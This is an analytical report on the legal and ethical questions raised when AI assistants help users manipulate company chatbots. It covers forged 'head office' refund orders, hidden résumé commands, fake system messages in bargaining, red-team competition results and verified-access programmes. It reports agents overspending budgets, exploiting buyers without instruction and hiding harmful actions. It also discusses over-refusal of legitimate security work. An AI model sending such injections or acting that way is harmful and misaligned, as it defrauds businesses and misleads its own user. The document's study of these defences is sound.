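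The tribunal in *Moffatt* found negligent misrepresentation, though people often describe the case as one about a chatbot making a contract. Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. Someone who has just manipulated a bot into giving an answer can hardly claim to have reasonably relied on it.

American statutes deal more directly with contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every state except New York has adopted, an "electronic agent" can make a contract even if no person knew what it was doing. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Under these rules, a deployer can't escape a contract merely because a machine made it, but can still argue fraud or mistake.

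Long before computers made contracts, courts refused to let buyers take advantage of an offer they must have known was a mistake. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), sellers of hare skins accidentally quoted their price per pound instead of per skin, making the goods about two-thirds cheaper. The buyer couldn't enforce the bargain because anyone in the trade would have noticed the error. A customer who tricks a bot into selling a £900 sofa for £1 has an even weaker claim, because she caused the mistake herself.

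*Quoine v B2C2* (2020) shows how the rule works when computers deal with each other. B2C2's trading program sold about 309 units of the cryptocurrency ether on Quoine's exchange for roughly 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market price. A fault at Quoine had cut off its market data, and B2C2's programmer had set the program to quote an extreme price if it found too few orders. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that the contracts were void for mistake.

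Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2. Because the programs only did what they were written to do, a majority asked what the programmer had known or believed between writing the program and the time of the trades. He hadn't known that anyone would trade under a mistaken belief, and he hadn't set the price to exploit one. One judge dissented, reasoning that any reasonable trader who learned of these trades would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

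The majority's approach would probably count against a user who tricks a bot. B2C2 won partly because nobody there had planned to exploit an error, whereas a user who sends a manipulative input knows what error she hopes to cause. A deal won by prompt injection therefore very likely wouldn't stand, although no court seems to have ruled on one. But if a retailer lets its bot offer discounts of up to 20% and a persistent customer haggles her way to 20%, she has a good claim to keep the discount.

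### The first four cases

The undeserved refund carries the clearest legal risk. In England, a customer who knowingly gives the bot a false reason to refund her worn coat commits fraud. Germany's computer fraud offence covers entering false data that leads to a payment. An American prosecutor could probably charge wire fraud, but is unlikely to do so over an $80 coat, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act probably adds little. The retailer can also demand its money back. It's unclear whether she would be criminally liable if her trick contained no false statement.

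In the case of the refused refund, whether the user commits fraud depends largely on whether they are owed the money. German fraud law requires an intention to gain something unlawfully, and someone with a due and enforceable claim to the money generally doesn't have one. Even then, forging an order might be an offence, because the 1986 act also made it a crime to forge data that could serve as evidence.

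English law gives her less certain protection. The Fraud Act borrows its definition of "gain" from older theft law, and in *R v Parkes* (1973), a blackmail case, a court treated collecting a genuine debt as a gain, so her defence would have to be that she wasn't dishonest. The Home Office's 2006 notes describe a test that partly depended on whether the defendant realised that others would consider her conduct dishonest. English courts have since dropped that part. A jury now decides what she believed about the facts and then applies ordinary people's standards. Her belief that the retailer owed her the money would help, but a jury might still consider it dishonest to impersonate head office. If she is right about the debt, the retailer probably can't recover the payment, since English law generally lets people keep a mistaken payment that discharged a real debt.

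An applicant who hides a command in his résumé telling an employer's AI system to rate him highly mainly harms other applicants, and the criminal law may not cover what he does. Lies on a résumé can be fraud. Jon Andrewes, who invented degrees to get senior jobs at a hospice and in the National Health Service, went to prison for it in 2017. But a hidden command needn't contain any false statement about the applicant. Under the CFAA, he doesn't bypass any access restriction, because the employer's own system opens the file. The employer can reject him if it notices the command, and may have grounds to dismiss him if it finds out after hiring him. The applicants he displaced would struggle to show that they had lost a job, and it isn't clear what they could sue for.

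Consumer law is the most promising way to challenge the product page. Businesses in the US, the UK and the EU may not mislead shoppers in ways that affect what they buy, and a false claim about a kettle's durability is unlawful on a product page whether or not an agent reads it. It is uncertain whether these rules cover an instruction that makes no claim about the kettle. A regulator could argue that the instruction misleads the shopper by corrupting the advice she relies on, which seems a good argument but is still a guess. The CFAA is a weaker basis for a challenge unless the instruction has a lasting effect. Text that plants a permanent preference in a chatbot's memory, as in Microsoft's examples of recommendation poisoning, looks more like damage than text that affects one search does.

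An assistant shouldn't treat these legal answers as moral ones. The trick on the product page could cost thousands of shoppers money, yet no current statute clearly forbids it. The customer with the faulty coat takes only what the retailer owes her, yet she might face a fraud charge in England for a method that would carry less legal risk in Germany. It's hard to believe that what she does is morally worse in England. Illegality is still a reason for an assistant to be cautious, because the user may be prosecuted and may not realize that the clever message she wants could be part of a crime.

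### What might reach the assistant's developer

Under section 7 of the Fraud Act, it is also an offence in English law to make or supply an article knowing that it is designed for fraud, or intending it to be used for fraud. An "article" can be electronic data, and the Home Office's examples include draft letters for advance-fee scams, in which victims pay upfront for a reward that never comes. A message written on request to trick a refund bot is fairly similar to those letters.

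The hardest thing to prove would be what the company knew. Its staff don't read each conversation as it happens, and a model can't be a defendant. A user may tell the assistant that her claim is false, but no court seems to have decided whether information in a chat counts as the company's knowledge. *Quoine* doesn't help much, because a language model doesn't follow steps that a programmer chose in advance.

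American law on helping someone else commit an offence also generally requires knowledge or intent. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies hadn't aided a terrorist attack simply by running services that the Islamic State also used. An assistant's developer could argue that it too offers a general service. But a court might treat the assistant differently because it writes the message itself and fits it to the user's order and the retailer's bot, while Twitter only hosted and recommended what its users wrote.

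Hacking law seems a less likely source of liability. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* points out that if someone uses an AI's output to hack another site, the hacking may violate the CFAA but the use of the AI doesn't. Cohen and colleagues argue that a developer that removes a model's safeguards and leaves the model connected to outside networks could be liable for recklessness if the model then breaks into someone else's computers. They had in mind incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had themselves broken into other organisations' systems. An assistant that only writes a message is further removed from any break-in, because the user decides whether to send it.

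The retailer could also try to sue the developer for negligence, though English courts and many American ones are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses between strangers. Its case would probably be stronger if the developer had released the assistant after its own tests showed that it readily wrote forged orders for anyone who asked. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record why they reduced a safeguard and who approved the decision, because evidence of careful risk assessment can help rebut a charge of recklessness.

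## Helping a user manipulate versus the assistant doing it

Someone who drafts a letter for a fraudster can commit an offence in England, but most people would still blame the fraudster more. How much blame a helper deserves depends partly on what the help was. An assistant can help with a trick in four ways:

- explaining how such tricks work, for instance that a bot may mistake a customer's text for an order from its operator
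- writing a message for this customer to send to this retailer's bot
- sending the message itself, if it can use a browser
- choosing to use a trick when the customer asked only for her money back

An assistant can choose a manipulative trick, write it and send it, all in response to one request. For example, if a customer types "get my refund", the assistant might forge an order from head office and paste it into the retailer's chat.

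### What makes a helper responsible

Philosophers disagree about whether complicity, or sharing in another person's wrongdoing, requires making a difference to the outcome. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that it doesn't. He discusses the 1945 firebombing of Dresden, a raid so large that hardly any single airman affected how many people died. Kutz holds each airman accountable for what they did together because each intentionally took part. On his view, an assistant that writes a trick for the customer who wore her coat all winter shares in the attempt, however little its text adds.

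This account requires an intention to take part, and it's disputed whether models have intentions. Carroll and colleagues proposed a workable test, which is whether an observer can understand a system as planning towards an objective. If a customer wants a refund that she says the shop doesn't owe her, and a model tailors a message to the weaknesses of the shop's bot, an observer can easily understand the model as working towards the refund. The same isn't true of a model that explains to a curious student why role confusion happens.

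Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), treat complicity as a matter of degree. One of their main cases is the aid agencies that fed refugees in camps controlled by people who had carried out the Rwandan genocide. They combine four factors, roughly like this:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

"Responsibility" covers whether the helper acted freely and what she knew or should have known. "Badness" is how bad the main wrong is. The formula's structure is useful even though nobody could put real numbers into it. Because responsibility multiplies everything, a helper gets no blame if she couldn't have known what she was helping with. Shared purpose is a separate term, so a helper who wants the wrong to succeed gets some blame even if her help was useless.

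In the undeserved refund case, the wrong is minor, but the assistant knows everything relevant because the customer has told it. In the refused refund case, if the customer is owed the money, there may be no theft to be complicit in, only the deception. It is harder to say whether an assistant shares a customer's purpose. A shopkeeper who sells a burglar a crowbar doesn't care whether the burglary succeeds, but an assistant that polishes the trick and adds a second message in case the bot asks for proof behaves more like someone who wants the trick to work.

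Lepora and Goodin judge contribution partly by how central the help was, how close it came to the final act, whether anyone could still reverse it, and whether the helper did any of the planning. These criteria give a rough order for the four kinds of help. An explanation is far from any particular refund. A draft is closer, but the customer can still delete it. Nobody can take back a message the assistant has already sent, and if the assistant also picks the trick, it has done the planning as well.

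Manipulating another system directly is not always worse than helping a user do it. If the customer has already written her forgery and wants the assistant to paste it into a chat window, sending it saves her about ten seconds, while writing it for her might have determined whether it worked.

Perhaps a language model can't deserve blame. If so, the factors apply to the company that trained it, which knows what kinds of request its model will agree to but not whether a particular customer is lying. Lepora and Goodin also accept that complicity is sometimes the right choice, as when more people would die if an aid agency left than if it stayed. So calling an assistant complicit doesn't settle whether it should have helped.

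### Help the user could get elsewhere

A user who gets a refusal can search a forum or ask another model, so refusing may not prevent the manipulation. In 1973, Bernard Williams discussed a similar case, in which George, an unemployed chemist, is offered a job in a weapons laboratory. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take it and do more harm. Williams thought it still mattered that George would be the one doing the work, and that we overlook this if we judge his choice only by its outcomes.

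An assistant may not have any integrity of this kind to protect. If it doesn't, the value of a refusal depends on how much manipulation it prevents, which varies with the kind of help. General explanations of prompt injection are easy to find, and governments publish some of them. But a message tailored to one customer's order isn't already available online, and the TACT-Bench results suggest that this kind of preparation matters.

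Askell and Carlsmith suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, because its answers work more like policies than like individual choices. Suppose, then, that 1,000 customers with worn coats ask for a trick, and that tricks written by an assistant work 40% of the time. If the assistant helps, 400 of them get a refund. If it refuses, suppose that:

- 300 give up
- 300 write their own message, which works 20% of the time, so 60 succeed
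- 400 go to a rival assistant that helps, so 160 succeed

The refusal cuts wrongful refunds from 400 to 220. If the rival also refuses, and half of its 400 customers give up while the rest write their own, the total falls to 100. The numbers are invented, but the problem with the excuse "they'd get it elsewhere" is that it depends on what the other company does. If both companies use it, all 400 tricks succeed.

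Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude to consider its counterfactual impact, such as whether the information is freely available, but they don't treat this as decisive. They think Claude can probably tell people which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, but should hesitate to give step-by-step instructions for making a dangerous gas. They write that providing those instructions without hesitation "isn't in line with its character", even if the user could find them elsewhere. This reasoning is closer to Williams's than to a calculation about outcomes.

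### Anthropic's rules on honesty and harm

Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, sets an unusually strict standard of honesty. Claude shouldn't even tell a white lie, such as saying it loves a gift it dislikes. But this standard doesn't forbid Claude from writing lies for its users, though other parts of the constitution might.

Askell and Carlsmith apply the honesty rules only to Claude's own sincere assertions. A persuasive essay or a role-play is a "performative" assertion, meaning both sides know it doesn't express Claude's own view. Whether Claude should help someone else deceive is a question about harm. Their examples include a research report on manipulation tactics, which might be fine, and help with manipulating a person into self-harm, which might not be.

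This matches how people usually judge ghostwriters and novelists, who can put false words in other people's mouths without lying themselves.

The rule distinguishes sharply between writing a message and sending it. Suppose a customer wants to reach a human by falsely saying that she wants to cancel her account. Claude could reasonably draft that line for her, because the lie is hers and the harm is small. Typing it into the company's chat on her behalf would bring Claude much closer to telling the lie itself.

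Askell and Carlsmith draw two comparisons about harm. A financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unprompted is more culpable than one who does so on the client's instructions. A locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. They add that all four behaved wrongly in some sense.

Explaining how prompt injection works is comparable to teaching a lockpicking class. Writing the injection for a user is more like cutting a key to a house whose address the customer has supplied. Facilitating harm is less serious than causing it directly, but it still counts against writing the injection. Under the constitution, Claude also should not produce deceptive or harmful text or help people who are trying to do harm.

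Askell and Carlsmith also hold that a user who gives false context is at least partly responsible for what follows. This makes the assistant's help with the refused refund easier to justify, because a customer who invents a debt deserves most of the blame. But the retailer still loses the money, and a developer that expects a fifth of such stories to be false can't treat each one as unforeseen.

### When the assistant does the bargaining

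An assistant that talks directly to a company's bot needs rules for how to treat the bot. Askell and Carlsmith discuss a very similar situation, in which Claude negotiates for one person against an AI agent, possibly another copy of Claude, that represents someone else. Claude needn't follow the other agent's instructions. It should be courteous if the other agent is, and may treat that agent with suspicion if it turns adversarial.

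Claude should be honest and considerate toward a human on the other side without representing that person's interests. With an AI system, it should keep the same core values while remaining "sensitive to relevant differences between humans and AIs". This is better read as requiring Claude to be honest with a company's bot by default. A refund bot may not have rational agency, so tricking it may not meet the constitution's definition of manipulation, which is bypassing someone's rational agency. But Claude should also basically never deceive anyone it interacts with, and lying to the bot deceives the people who rely on it, even if the bot isn't deceived.

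Suppose a user's assistant is negotiating with a dealer's bot over a used car, and her reservation price, the most she would pay, is £9,000. The assistant could decline to reveal that limit, bluff that it is £8,000, lie that another dealer has offered the same car for £7,800, or send the bot a fake system message ordering it to accept £7,000.

Albert Carr gave the classic defence of bluffing in *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (1968). He compared business to poker, where players expect deception and nobody thinks worse of a player who bluffs well. On his view, a businessperson who stays within the law and the rules of the game may mislead opponents in ways that would be wrong among friends.

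Critics replied that poker players choose to play, while business also affects workers and customers who never agreed to the rules. The philosopher Thomas Carson offers a narrower defence, arguing that a lie involves vouching for the truth of what one says, and that experienced negotiators don't vouch for statements about their limits. The American Bar Association takes a similar line. Its model rules bar lawyers from making false statements of material fact for a client, but according to a comment on the rule, statements about what settlement a client would accept ordinarily don't count as such.

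This convention excuses the bluff about £8,000 but not the invented rival offer, which a dealer might reasonably believe and act on. The fake system message is a different kind of act, because a dealer can discount a bluff and keep bargaining, but a successful injection leaves no one bargaining for the dealer. Even Carr's poker analogy would not excuse it, since poker players may bluff but not mark the cards.

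The convention probably doesn't cover Claude's bluffs either. If Anthropic says publicly that Claude doesn't lie, a dealer has good reason to believe what it says about a buyer's limit. The user can benefit from this by actually authorising only £8,000, so that her assistant can truthfully say it isn't authorised to pay more. But if she plans to raise the limit as soon as the dealer refuses, the statement starts to mislead.

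### Experiments with bargaining agents

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan (2026). *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment on how such agents behave, a competition in which 278 participants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents then held 180,098 negotiations over things like the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer.

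One entry, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection to make opponents reveal their bargaining positions. When an opponent then proposed worse terms than it had revealed, the agent asked how it was supposed to accept them, a technique from the negotiation writer Chris Voss. It was among the best agents at claiming value for itself, but it ranked in the bottom 12% for opponent satisfaction, which hurt its overall result.

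That penalty existed because the organisers counted satisfaction ratings from the opposing AI agents. Someone buying one chair from a stranger has little reason to care what rating the seller's bot gives. The negotiations were also one-off, so no opponent could later refuse to deal with the agent. The result therefore gives a user only a weak selfish reason to avoid injection.

A better reason is that other methods worked. The agent that earned the most points in the rental and job negotiations planned in detail before making offers and hid its reasoning from its opponents, without needing to extract information from them. Those opponents gave it the second-highest satisfaction score in the competition. But Vaccaro and colleagues didn't compare honest agents with bluffing ones or test injection systematically, so we still don't know whether honesty lowers an agent's score, or by how much.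 Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* quotes Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, as saying that AI negotiators "can be exploited in ways humans cannot be exploited".

The user's own assistant can also be manipulated. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market from Microsoft, tests how psychological persuasion, fake credentials and prompt injection distort what agents buy. If a seller's bot tries to inject commands, the assistant might try to do the same in return. Carson thinks bluffing is usually permissible against someone who is probably bluffing too, but that argument doesn't justify injection, because the assistant can protect its user by ignoring the commands or buying elsewhere.

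Agents can also win or lose a lot of money without any prompt injection. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate over 50 real products, with five budgets for each product. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other. Compared with a match between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a weaker buyer paid about 1% to 2% more, and a weaker seller received about 7% to 14% less. The average price in this comparison was over $1.4 million, so the percentages mostly reflect expensive items such as houses. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

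Some AI buyers ignored their instructions and went over budget. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 11.8% of cases, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives the example of an agent with $500 to spend on an iPhone that agreed to pay $900.

Zhu and colleagues also found that buyers with larger budgets bargained less hard. Average discounts differed by nearly nine percentage points between budgets. Part of this difference is automatic, since a buyer whose budget is below the list price can't make a valid deal without a discount. Still, the finding is another reason for the user with £9,000 to authorise only £8,000.

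The most relevant finding on unrequested tactics is that some sellers asked buyers for their budget early on, then quoted prices close to it, even above the list price. Several of the weaker buyers answered and paid. Zhu and colleagues report that the sellers were instructed to maximise profit within certain limits, so the models seem to have adopted this tactic without being told to. Asking a customer's budget is an ordinary sales technique, not an injection, but the finding shows how an instruction to get the best price can lead an agent to exploit a weakness that nobody told it to look for.

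A user who asks her assistant for the best price on a car hasn't asked it to send a forged message, and she may never see the chat in which it does. If the dealer later complains of fraud, it will contact her. The assistant therefore has more reason to avoid a trick it thought of itself than one she requested, and if a tactic is borderline, it should show her the message before sending it.

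## Red-teaming and permission to attack

A retailer's own staff can also send its refund bot a forged order from head office, and if the bot pays, they have found a weakness before a customer did. *Red-teaming* means attacking a system to find its weaknesses so that someone can fix them, and *authorisation* is the system owner's permission to do so. The fifth case, in which a developer asks for attacks on a bot she says is hers, involves both.

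### What testers do

To test a refund bot, the tester starts with an outcome the retailer wants to prevent, such as a refund to somebody who returned nothing. The tester sets up a copy of the bot with invented customers and orders, sends it attacks, and checks which actions it takes. Reading its replies isn't enough, because a bot can do something forbidden and then describe the conversation as routine. After the developers change something, the tester runs the attacks again.

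Some companies have staff for this and others hire specialist firms. Some also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws.

A useful weakness report lets someone else reproduce the problem. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) built each test scenario from an ordinary task, the place where the attack text goes in, the harmful action, and criteria for success. A report on a real bot needs much the same information, plus the model's version and how often the attack works. The frequency matters because many attacks that succeeded in their study failed when the researchers reran them on the same model.

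### The 2026 competition

That study describes a public competition on indirect prompt injection, run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI companies and government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier contest that collected 1.8 million attacks on 22 models.

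In most of the 2026 scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. An attacker has planted text in a marketing email to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

Success rates ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which real attackers rarely do. But even the 0.5% rate understates the risk from a determined attacker, because it counts every clumsy first try and the attacker needs only one success. By the end, participants had succeeded at least once against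 Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The organisers then tried a selection of the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others, while none that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, succeeded on Opus. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A small in-house team could easily have missed that template, which is a good reason to include many outside participants.

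Each AI company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, received all the attacks. The public got 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on no closed model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains that security tests have to keep changing because attackers keep adapting, and that CAISI will use the data to improve its own tests.

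It's harder to show that the contest made any model safer. Of the selected attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the contest, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is a big improvement, but nothing in the study links it to the contest.

### What permission changes

An attack on a refund bot may use the same text whoever requests it, but permission affects whether the attack wrongs anyone. A retailer that commissions a test of its own bot has asked for the attack, and if a forged order fools the bot, the retailer learns of a weakness it wanted to find. Because the test wrongs nobody, an assistant that writes the forged order isn't complicit in any wrongdoing.

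But an owner can only agree to risks that are hers to take. If the developer tests her live bot, it might read out a customer's address, and she has no right to accept that risk on the customer's behalf. She can avoid this problem by testing a copy of the bot that uses invented customer data.

Several companies may also have a say over one bot. The Chevrolet dealership's chatbot came from Fullpath and ran on OpenAI's model, so the dealership could consent to attacks that risked its own money, but perhaps not to many others. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to bypass the guardrails in Anthropic's products by jailbreaking or prompt injection without the company's authorisation. A developer whose bot runs on Claude can presumably test whether it refunds too much, because she set the refund limit, but she may need Anthropic's agreement to test whether it will produce something Anthropic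 forbids.

The developer can give permission to attack her own bot, but the transfer results suggest that the text the assistant writes may work just as well on a stranger's. Even an honest developer could later leak it or put it to another use. This doesn't make it wrong to help her, but an assistant should consider how widely an attack would work as well as who owns the first target.

### Whether to believe the developer

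An assistant could take her word for it. If the bot can give away $80 at most, a mistake costs little, and people who want a whole set of attacks with a note of what each one tests are probably more often developers than thieves (though nobody seems to have measured this). But anyone who gets a refusal can ask again and claim to own the bot. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) told four models that they were conducting an authorised test, and no refusal persisted in any of the 400 runs. However, his software answered early refusals by restating the authorisation, and he tried no other framing for comparison.

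Asking about the scope of the test helps, even though a stranger can make up answers. The assistant can ask what the bot may do, what counts as a failure, where the test will run and what instructions the bot has. A real developer needs to settle these things anyway and can paste in the system prompt. If a stranger invents the answers, the assistant will fit its attacks to a made-up bot, which, judging from TACT-Bench, probably makes them less effective.

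The assistant can also limit its help to a test environment. It might write attacks that try to make the bot reveal a planted code word rather than send money to a real account. The developer still learns whether her bot obeys planted instructions, while a thief would have to adapt these attacks to steal money, which may not be hard. An assistant that works directly in the developer's code can also see whether she is able to open the bot's settings and start a test copy, which is much better evidence of control than typing "it's mine". It isn't proof, since people steal code and publish it.

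The last option is to require a verified account. This makes lying riskier, because the company knows who asked, but it doesn't establish whether the user owns this particular bot.

A model may judge permission badly even when it has the facts. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 135 pairs of tasks. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to send a client's contact list to a colleague. The two tasks differ only in a label, added by the software, that marks the memo's author as verified or unverified by the company. The agent should comply if the author is verified and refuse otherwise. Without labels or a list of what the user may do, models got both tasks right in 5.8% of pairs, essentially by chance, because the two tasks looked identical. With the labels and the list, they got both right in 49% of pairs.

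Siu and colleagues conclude that the software around the model should check permissions. But they also calculated that a check that blocked every forbidden action would raise the score only to 63%. Such a check can't make an over-cautious model do what it should. Their agents were handling office tasks, not writing attacks, and a chat assistant usually has less information to judge by than those agents had.

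For an ordinary refund bot, questions about scope and a harmless test target seem enough. If the bot can reset passwords or read medical records, the assistant has good reason to ask for evidence of permission from outside the conversation.

### Verified-access programmes

Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that relax their models' security restrictions for people they have vetted. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) justifies this as a way to get strong models to trusted defenders before attackers use AI at scale. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026, and OpenAI's Daybreak has had two since August.

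| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, red-teaming, building attack tools |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Testing critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Code review, malware analysis, incident response |
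| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, red-teaming, building exploits |

An individual who wants Defense Access must prove her identity with a government document and possibly a selfie, and describe her security work. For Red Team Access, an in-house team must show that its organisation has a real security programme, name the team's leader, provide evidence such as professional certificates, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic therefore checks the team but relies on the team's word that individual tests are approved. A firm that tests clients' systems needs a separate approval. In every tier, Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with stated malicious intent.

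Individuals who want Daybreak Blue need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Blue approval reduces refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reduces them only for Daybreak Red. Red also gives access to models built for security work. One of these, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95% of advanced security requests in OpenAI's internal tests, far more than the standard model, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*.

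Neither company's programme description mentions attacks on AI agents, though such attacks probably qualify. OpenAI covers "systems, applications, accounts, networks, or data" that the user owns or has explicit permission to test, and a refund bot is an application. But both companies list red-teaming under tiers that individuals can't apply for, so a developer working alone may not get the help that a company's security team would.

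She may not need either programme. Anthropic's programme changes only its cybersecurity safeguards, and a polite message that tricks a refund bot may not register as hacking. If the model refuses because the message looks like fraud, a verified account might make no difference.

### Testing without permission

Requiring permission gives a company some control over what the public learns about its failures. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argue that this is already a problem with AI companies' own models. The companies' terms prohibited most research into sensitive flaws, and Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers suspended by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced copyrighted work. Researchers who fear suspension may pick safer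 topics or tell only a few friends what they find.

Longpre and colleagues want two promises from AI companies. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company wouldn't sue people for good-faith research. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it wouldn't close their accounts, and would give them a fair appeal if it did so by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for a time, usually 90 days, avoid disrupting the service, and stop as soon as they came across other people's data. Protection would depend on how researchers behave, so someone without the right connections would have the same protection as a professor.

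*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a follow-up paper with many of the same contributors, deals with what happens after someone finds a flaw. It proposes a standard report form, disclosure programmes that cover more than traditional security bugs, and a coordinating body to pass reports to every affected company. The competition's transfer results support creating such a body, since an attack that breaks one model may well break several others.

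These proposals are about AI companies, but part of the argument also applies to a retailer or a social network that runs a bot. If an outsider had tricked Meta's support assistant into resetting the password on her own second Instagram account and then told Meta, she would have helped the owners of the hijacked accounts. Testing the trick on a stranger's account would have harmed one of the people she meant to protect.

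Under a 2022 U.S. Justice Department policy, prosecutors should not bring charges over good-faith security research, meaning testing done solely to find or fix flaws, in a way designed to avoid harm, where the findings mainly serve security. A customer who claims to be testing a refund bot but keeps the $80 wouldn't qualify. The policy doesn't stop the retailer from suing, so a company's promise not to sue would still matter.

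Researchers also asked for an exemption from the US copyright law against breaking digital locks so that they could study generative AI for bias and similar faults. The government refused in October 2024 on the advice of the Copyright Office, which thought the main obstacles were companies' control over their own platforms rather than the law. If the Office was right, an exemption would have helped less than a promise from companies not to close researchers' accounts.

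Companies have reasons to limit permission for red-teaming. Their terms are meant to deter malicious users, and Longpre and colleagues accept that distinguishing those users from researchers is the hard part of a technical safe harbour. They suggest that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers in advance. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some model-safety research after reading a draft of their proposal, but its current policies still ban "unsolicited safety testing".

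Verified programmes turn people away too. Anthropic may reject applicants whose identity it can't confirm or whose main business isn't defence, and it is more cautious where it thinks someone might pass the capabilities on or a government might demand access. According to The Next Web, OpenAI also warns that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks of misuse and misalignment. These concerns seem a fair reason to restrict a model that can break into networks, but they are a weaker reason to refuse someone who wants ten test messages for a chatbot.

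### When assistants refuse defenders

Over-refusal means declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. Campbell, Kale and colleagues measured it in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), using 2,390 conversations from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate. The researchers used text patterns to detect refusals, and also counted vague answers that left out the useful details as refusals.

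The models refused 12.2% of requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. Refusal rates varied more by type of task than by model. The models refused 43.8% of requests about making a system harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest.

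Most surprisingly, models refused more often when students said they were authorised, for instance by mentioning that they were on the defending team. Models refused 21.8% of these requests, compared with 11.6% of the others. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate such claims with people trying to trick them.

That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Students may have mentioned their authorisation mainly when a task was sensitive, which could itself explain the refusals. The researchers partly addressed this by removing the claims from refused prompts, and the refusal rate for those tasks fell to 13.7%. But some refusals would probably have disappeared on a second try anyway. The most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for requests containing both an attack word and a claim of authorisation, seems to be based on only about ten conversations,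 judging from the other percentages.

All three models date from 2024, and none of the eight task categories was about attacking AI agents. Still, if the effect is real, the assistant may be less likely to help the developer in the fifth case, because she will naturally explain that the bot is hers. A thief, meanwhile, can learn which phrasing works and use it.

Newer models also seem to react to how a request looks. The agents in SudoBench failed 37% of authorised requests even when the software told them who had permission, and the reason they gave most often was that the material was sensitive. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates from leading models. In *The safety penalty*, a post on the blog of Cisco's security research group, Bianco (2026) complains that restrictive models hamper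 teams responding to an attack.

In InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, security professionals complain that the same request can get a full answer one day and a refusal the next, even after a company has verified them. Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security firm NCC Group, says it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. Some teams now run open-weight models on their own machines, and Chris Thompson, head of the security company RemoteThreat, thinks the restrictions push law-abiding testers towards Chinese ones. Attackers can use the same models, so a refusal may delay the developer without protecting anyone's bot.

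## Knowledge that serves both attack and defence

A developer who tests her own bot with a forged order from head office needs the same text as a thief. Such knowledge is *dual-use*, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Lockpicking and virology are also dual-use, yet societies treat them very differently, so the label gives little guidance on how to treat a piece of knowledge. That depends on how much the knowledge helps attackers and defenders.

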